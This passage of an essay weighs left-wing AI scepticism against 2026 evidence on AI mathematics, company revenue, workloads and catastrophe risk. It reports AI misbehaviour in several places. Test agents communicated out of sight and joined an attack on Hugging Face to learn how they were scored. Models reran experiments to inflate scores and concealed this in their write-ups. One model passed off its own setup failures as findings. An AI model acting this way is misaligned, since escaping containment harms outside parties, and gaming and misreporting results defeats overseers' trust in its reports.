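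Kagan-Kans pointed out that Bender's argument is about what text alone can teach a model "in principle". No improvement in the models could refute that claim, so people who repeat it as a fact about AI's abilities have misunderstood it. This is a good criticism of those people, but it is rather generous to Bender, because the octopus in her thought experiment was supposed to fail at a practical task.

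Kagan-Kans then asked how AI could be a con when so many people were choosing to use it. AI companies' revenues were growing five- to tenfold a year, and ChatGPT had spread faster than any earlier consumer technology. Kagan-Kans also thought it was contradictory to warn that bosses would replace workers with a machine that couldn't do their jobs, but managers can lay people off to pay for software that doesn't work. Consumer use is harder for the critics to explain, because people who keep paying for a chatbot have had time to find out whether it is any good.

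Kagan-Kans thought that people who believe AI is fake have nothing to do except wait for the bubble to burst, and so leave the important decisions to others. The magazine n+1 had predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, but within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that Kagan-Kans considered capable of changing daily life. Apart from politicians such as Bernie Sanders, Kagan-Kans saw hardly anyone on the left working out what a basic income should look like after mass job losses, or how a treaty might slow the race to superintelligence. The article also included a sympathetic explanation for the distrust from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI research programme at Cambridge. He said that newcomers hear chief executives warn that AI might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or don't believe it.

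Merchant replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, which called Transformer an effective altruist newsletter. He pointed to polls showing Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres and to popular proposals for regulation in New York, Colorado and California. The public had also cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studio executives using AI against them. Merchant admitted that AI executives were responsible for some of the public's fear.

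This is a strong answer to the claim that the left has abandoned the politics of AI. It doesn't show that the left understands the technology, since a movement can win votes while being wrong about what it opposes. But the campaigns Merchant mentioned don't depend on the stochastic parrot argument, because a union that bargains over AI is assuming that management might find it useful.

Gita Jackson was much ruder about the article. In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Jackson wrote that every leftist they knew loved high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that the question to ask about AI was who benefits from it. Jackson had once believed Silicon Valley's promises of less work for everyone, then watched Uber and Lyft take over an industry and make people work more. Jackson's argument is quite close to Sadowski's Luddism, and a better language model wouldn't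 refute it.

Jackson also tried to defend the autocomplete argument, but less successfully. Jackson wrote that a simple calculation is still simple when done billions of times, and that AI still often failed to count the Rs in "strawberry". The first claim misses Kagan-Kans's point, which was about what the calculations produce together. Newton had used the strawberry error in 2024 as an example of critics fixating on AI's mistakes, and newer models had mostly stopped making it.

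### Advice to the left

Catherine Bracy, of the advocacy group TechEquity, found Merchant persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy argued that it doesn't matter politically whether artificial general intelligence is close, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for dealing with it. She thought the left was gaining ground largely because the industry behaved so badly. She also said AI safety groups had more money and seemed to save their harshest criticism for people like her.

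Bracy's main complaint was that progressive work on AI "lacks soul", because progressives talk about corporate power and surveillance capitalism while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what it means to be human. The most compelling case for regulation she had heard came from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. She had recently attended a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and had never met 97% of the people in the room. The guests ranged from Sanders supporters to Bannon supporters, and they wrote a joint declaration that combined limits on corporate power with protection for families.

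Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, also wanted the left to take AI more seriously. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he complained that the left called AI useless and then warned that plutocrats would use it to oppress the world. He wanted the left to choose between protecting human jobs even where machines were cheaper, for the sake of dignity and to keep people in charge, and letting AI do the work, taxing the proceeds and sharing them out as income. Douthat noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk already seemed open to the second option, so the left should think about what terms to accept and how much power the deal would leave with the rich. He also asked whether the left was prepared to say that human beings are special, given how many of its thinkers had spent years questioning the idea.

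### How much of this applies to This Machine Kills

Kagan-Kans's case against Bender barely weakens Sadowski and Ongweso's main argument. A hospital group that owns a chatbot has more power over its therapists whether or not the chatbot understands anything. But the hosts have also readily joined others in dismissing the technology. When Sequoia and Goldman Sachs questioned the spending on AI in 2024, the hosts wrote that capital had finally come to share their scepticism of generative AI. Newton's argument about the ceiling and Kagan-Kans's evidence about consumers both apply to that scepticism.

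The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, makes a different criticism of Zitron. Piper says that he doubts so many things at once, including whether AI has any uses, whether the revenue is real and whether the data centres will ever exist, that it is impossible to tell which doubts are plausible. Ongweso shares Zitron's interest in the gap between spending and revenue, but the hosts can't share all of his doubts, since they have devoted episodes to people fighting data centres that companies are building.

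Bracy's criticism fits the show better than anything in Transformer, though she doesn't mention it either. The hosts spend a lot of time on structural economics, though they have also let healthcare workers talk about what AI might do to their jobs. Douthat's demand for a clear goal is harder for them to meet. Sadowski has said a good deal about which machines to refuse, but much less about what to do with one that is useful and likely to put people out of work. The hosts would probably reject Douthat's second option, a tax on AI profits, because it would leave AI's owners in charge, but so would his first option.

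People in AI safety could also say that ownership isn't the only thing that matters. Newton and Roose said they would take catastrophic risks seriously, and one of their examples was the swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI owned the agents but had lost control of them. The Luddite question of whom a machine serves isn't much help when it no longer serves anyone, and a publicly owned AI company could have the same accident. Sadowski and Ongweso could fairly reply that private companies racing each other for profit make such accidents more likely.

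The journalist Garrison Lovely had tried to bring these two concerns together in 2024 with "Can Humanity Survive AI?", a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. For the story, Lovely interviewed Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, about the evidence that AI could drive humanity extinct and why Bengio had started to worry about it. Most Interesting People released the conversation as *Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice with humanity's future*. That June, Lovely went on the podcast Clearer Thinking to discuss whether the far left and effective altruists were the only people who took radical equality seriously, in an episode called *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* Kagan-Kans didn't include Lovely among the exceptions to the left's neglect of AI.

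## The main disagreements and the evidence on them

Several of the claims that the critics traded with Newton and Kagan-Kans were predictions, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### GPT-5 and what came after

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went badly. Zitron said in *Monologue* (2025) that ChatGPT's fandom-like following had become a huge problem for the company. A few days later, Sadowski and Ongweso discussed the "massive claims-reality gap" in *419. The Launch of a Stillborn God* (2025), and what it revealed about an industry that was spending so much to produce "normal" or "mid" (mediocre) technologies. Their reading list included the New Yorker article "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

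In their notes to the episode, Sadowski and Ongweso didn't predict that AI progress would stall. Zitron said the models would always be much as they were in 2025, Marcus expected a lasting slowdown, and n+1 thought progress was about to end. Newton and Kagan-Kans expected the models to keep improving.

The models kept improving. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to take a company's word for it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards such a proof for most of her career. In November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*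 (2026) that this already felt like last week's news, because OpenAI and Anthropic had since proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations are hard. Another OpenAI paper soon settled how steeply the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size, a question dating from the late 1960s.

AI models sometimes need little human help, as with the new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another that achieved proportional time by making random choices. For decades nobody could achieve it without randomness. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*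 (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked and simplified the argument.

The invariant subspace problem is a better test of the stochastic parrot argument. The problem is whether every operator, a rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space around in a regular way, must leave some smaller flat slice of the space in place, apart from the trivial cases. In finite dimensions the answer is yes. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how two mathematicians announced in 2013 that the answer was also yes for Hilbert spaces, the kind that matters most in physics, but withdrew their paper after a gap was found. Another paper made the same claim in 2023. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic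 published a five-page proof by Claude that the answer is no.

Claude had seen a related construction that OpenAI published in October, but that one solved an easier problem, and Claude had to combine its building blocks differently. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the proof through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces.

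In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus was supposed to fail when it met a really new problem. A model that recombined sentences from the existing literature would have had plenty of material for the wrong answer here. Bender and Koller could still reply that their argument covered only systems trained on form alone, which Claude isn't. That reply defends their 2020 paper, but not the use of "stochastic parrot" to predict what current models can't do.

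The forecasts of a technical stall failed, but this doesn't refute the arguments about ownership and arguably makes them more pressing. An internal Anthropic research model found the invariant subspace proof, and Anthropic decides who can use its internal models. The papers can also be hard for outsiders to follow. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's Unique Games paper so badly written that she thought it impossible to read without AI help, and she used OpenAI's AI to read it.

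AI is still much worse at some kinds of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper still couldn't match its method.

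Epoch also tried models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the standards a human employee would have to meet, and that every piece of work would have been sent back for revision. GPT-6 Astra set up one pilot experiment so badly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including newer versions, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard.

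These results support Bender and Hanna's warning that employers who replace staff with chatbots will need someone to correct the mistakes, but they give less support to the idea that the software can't do the work at all. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Owen and Bye also call progress "exceptionally fast". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say much the same in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests advanced models.

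One likely reason for the unevenness is that proofs are easier to check than research plans. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point about benchmarks, most of which cover narrow tasks with verifiable answers. Epoch plans to expand its research test and run it again. If models start to pass tests like this, where success is a matter of judgment, Bender and Hanna's claim that AI can't do the jobs it is sold for will lose most of its support. If scores stay near 65% for several more generations of models, people who expect AI to replace most office workers soon will have to explain why.

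### Revenue, losses and the crash

People who talk about an AI bubble can mean that hardly anyone wants the product, that nobody can sell it at a profit, or that a crash is coming. The evidence for each claim is very different.

There is plainly demand for AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners, which makes its revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. Even so, critics can't dismiss this much growth as curiosity or as bosses forcing chatbots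 on their staff.

The evidence on profit is more evenly balanced. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. That is awful, but lower than the $2.60 implied by Zitron's earlier figures for the company, which had it spending $34 billion to earn $13.07 billion. The comparison is rough because adjusted losses leave out some costs.

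Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit in the second quarter. In the third, it lost $567 million on its operations, or about three cents for each dollar of revenue, and blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic's operating results are a serious problem for Zitron's argument that AI companies lose money on each customer and so lose more as they grow. The company grew enormously, and for at least one quarter its revenue covered all its operating costs, including the cost of serving its customers. Zitron could reply that one profitable quarter followed by a loss doesn't make a sustainable business, but he had made the stronger claim that neither company had any path to profitability.

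Zitron also argues that AI has become cheaper only because investors subsidise the price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost around 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Epoch measured what users pay, so the figures could reflect some subsidy. But subsidies can't plausibly explain a 750-fold drop, because a company that charged such a small fraction of its costs would have losses many times its revenue.

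It is much harder to say whether a crash is coming, and Ongweso and Zitron have better evidence on this point. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, around thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

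Spending on hardware is also far ahead of sales. On 17 November, the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is roughly four times what Anthropic and OpenAI earned between them. This differs somewhat from the gap Ongweso describes, because chips last for several years and companies like Google and Meta also use them for their own products, but someone still has to earn the money back eventually. Two days after Nvidia's results, Sadowski and Ongweso discussed what they called its "unwinding as the central bank of AI". A doubling of revenue doesn't look like unwinding, although lenders and suppliers often have their best quarters just before a bust.

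A crash would prove Zitron right about the investment but wouldn't prove much about the technology. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have to publish as public companies should settle the argument about profit sooner. If Zitron is right about subsidies, prices will rise steeply once shareholders tire of covering losses, and many customers will leave. If both companies can pay for new models out of what they earn from old ones, he will have been wrong about profit as well as timing.

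### Whether AI saves work

AI companies promise their products will save people time. Sadowski expects owners to use any time saved to get more out of their workers, and Bender and Hanna expect jobs to get worse. In March 2026 Sadowski and Ongweso devoted episode 449, "Efficiently Drowning in Work", to two studies of workloads and said the show's thinking had been "validated yet again".

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described one of the studies in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). They spent eight months observing work at an American technology company with about 200 employees and interviewed more than 40 of them. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that other people used to do, and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. Many found the tools exciting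 at first and only later noticed how much they had taken on.

The Wall Street Journal's *AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense* (2026) reported on the other study, which was larger but less detailed and used data from ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. The study compared workers' computer activity before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email and messaging more than doubled, while uninterrupted work fell by 9%. People may start using AI because they are getting busier, so AI didn't necessarily cause the increase.

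These findings fit Sadowski's expectation that owners will benefit from the time AI saves. But he and Ongweso usually describe bosses who impose AI on workers, while people at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied intensified their own work without being told to, which makes it harder to identify what a Luddite should resist. The study also covers only one firm, in an industry whose workers are unusually keen on new software.

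A September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech is weaker evidence for the other side than it first appears. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) asked 637 British and American scientists about their use of AI. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But Google sells AI, and people are bad at judging how much time it saves them. When Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR timed 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, though it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since, but self-reports haven't necessarily become more reliable.

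About 41% of the scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk, a pattern Sadowski and Ongweso would recognise. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI speeds up one stage of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. People can save seven hours a week and still have more to do. But a scientist with too many promising ideas is in a better position than an office worker answering twice as many messages, and it would be odd to call both victims of intensification.

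Employers haven't gained as much as the individual time savings would suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Sadowski and Ongweso discussed this kind of "productivity paradox" in episode 419. Hong and colleagues use the same phrase for the gap between AI's test scores and its economic impact, and they think the impact lags because a person still has to check and fix work that is 65% right. On that explanation, critics shouldn't rely on the paradox lasting, because companies will hand over each task as soon as AI gets good enough at it.

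None of these studies can show whether AI leaves workers better off. A stronger study would give AI to randomly chosen teams for a year or more and compare their hours, pay and staffing, as well as their output, with those of teams that had not yet received it. It would also need to include call centres and hospitals, where workers have less say in how they use the software.

### Warnings of catastrophe

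If talk of extinction is a way to sell AI, it should come mostly from people who profit from AI, and they should stop once they no longer profit. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. A cynic could call Hubinger's estimate advertising, but it is much harder to say that about Coxon's warning, because he gave up his job at Anthropic and criticised its main competitor as well.

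The resignation shows that some of the fear is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The resignation is also compatible with Gebru and Torres's account of TESCREAL, and a company can use an honest employee's fear in its marketing. The critics' accusation still applies to particular executives who warn of disaster while raising money, but it doesn't explain why people in AI safety are worried.

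The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence about the danger. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents (AI systems that act on their own), which it had supposedly isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that around 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

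That is a long way from extinction, and people can be alarmed by it without believing in superintelligence. But a real company did lose control of its own systems, as AI safety researchers had warned could happen. Epoch's two models were also trying to raise a score when they reran experiments to get lucky results. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that the models recognised this would inflate the numbers and did it anyway.

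California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If true, this would fit the view of critics who blame the race for profit, but it wouldn't rule out the safety researchers' explanation, since careless companies and systems that are hard to control make each other worse. Incidents like this can't settle whether the chance of extinction is 10% or close to zero, but they can show whether control is getting easier. If agents keep escaping their limits at companies that really try to contain them, corporate negligence won't be enough to explain the escapes.

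### Whether scepticism has weakened the left

Kagan-Kans thinks that if the left believes AI is fake, it will leave the important decisions to others, while Merchant thinks the left is already winning. Opinion polls give Merchant some support. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. However, a later Pew analysis found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned. If so, left-wing podcasts probably didn't cause the concern, and the left can't assume that concerned voters will vote for it.

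Opposition to data centres has had more obvious results. Data Center Watch, which tracks the protests, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025. That November, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia, with around 60% of the vote, after campaigns about rising power bills in which data centres were a major issue. By October 2026, general political shows were covering the fight. Regunberg, Smucker and DaSilva (2026) interviewed two people about the grassroots resistance in Indiana and what it meant for the backlash against the technology companies in *Dispatch from the Frontlines of the Data Center Wars*.

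In episode 482, "Be the Investment Risk You Want to See in the World", Sadowski and Ongweso argued that even very local resistance can scare off investors. They linked to reports of an Australian data centre group whose shares fell 44% and of an insurer selling cover against the backlash. The shares fell after a profit warning, which could have had causes other than local resistance. The insurance is better evidence, because an insurer wouldn't offer it unless developers were worried enough to buy it.

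It isn't clear whether scepticism about the technology helped or hurt the opposition to data centres. People who live near a proposed data centre object to the noise, the water use and their electricity bills, however capable the AI it will run. Bernie Sanders, who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Sadowski and Ongweso also want to stop them, but for quite different reasons.

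Elections for Congress can't settle the matter either. Voters in the November 2026 midterms were weighing many issues, and a Democrat who won near a disputed data centre might have won anyway. A better test would be whether unions that prepared for capable AI got better terms on layoffs, retraining and surveillance than unions that expected it to fail. Kagan-Kans's criticism is strongest when applied to unions. A union that bargains on the assumption that AI can't do its members' jobs may sign a contract that leaves them unprotected once it can, whereas a town can block a data centre without knowing what AI can do.
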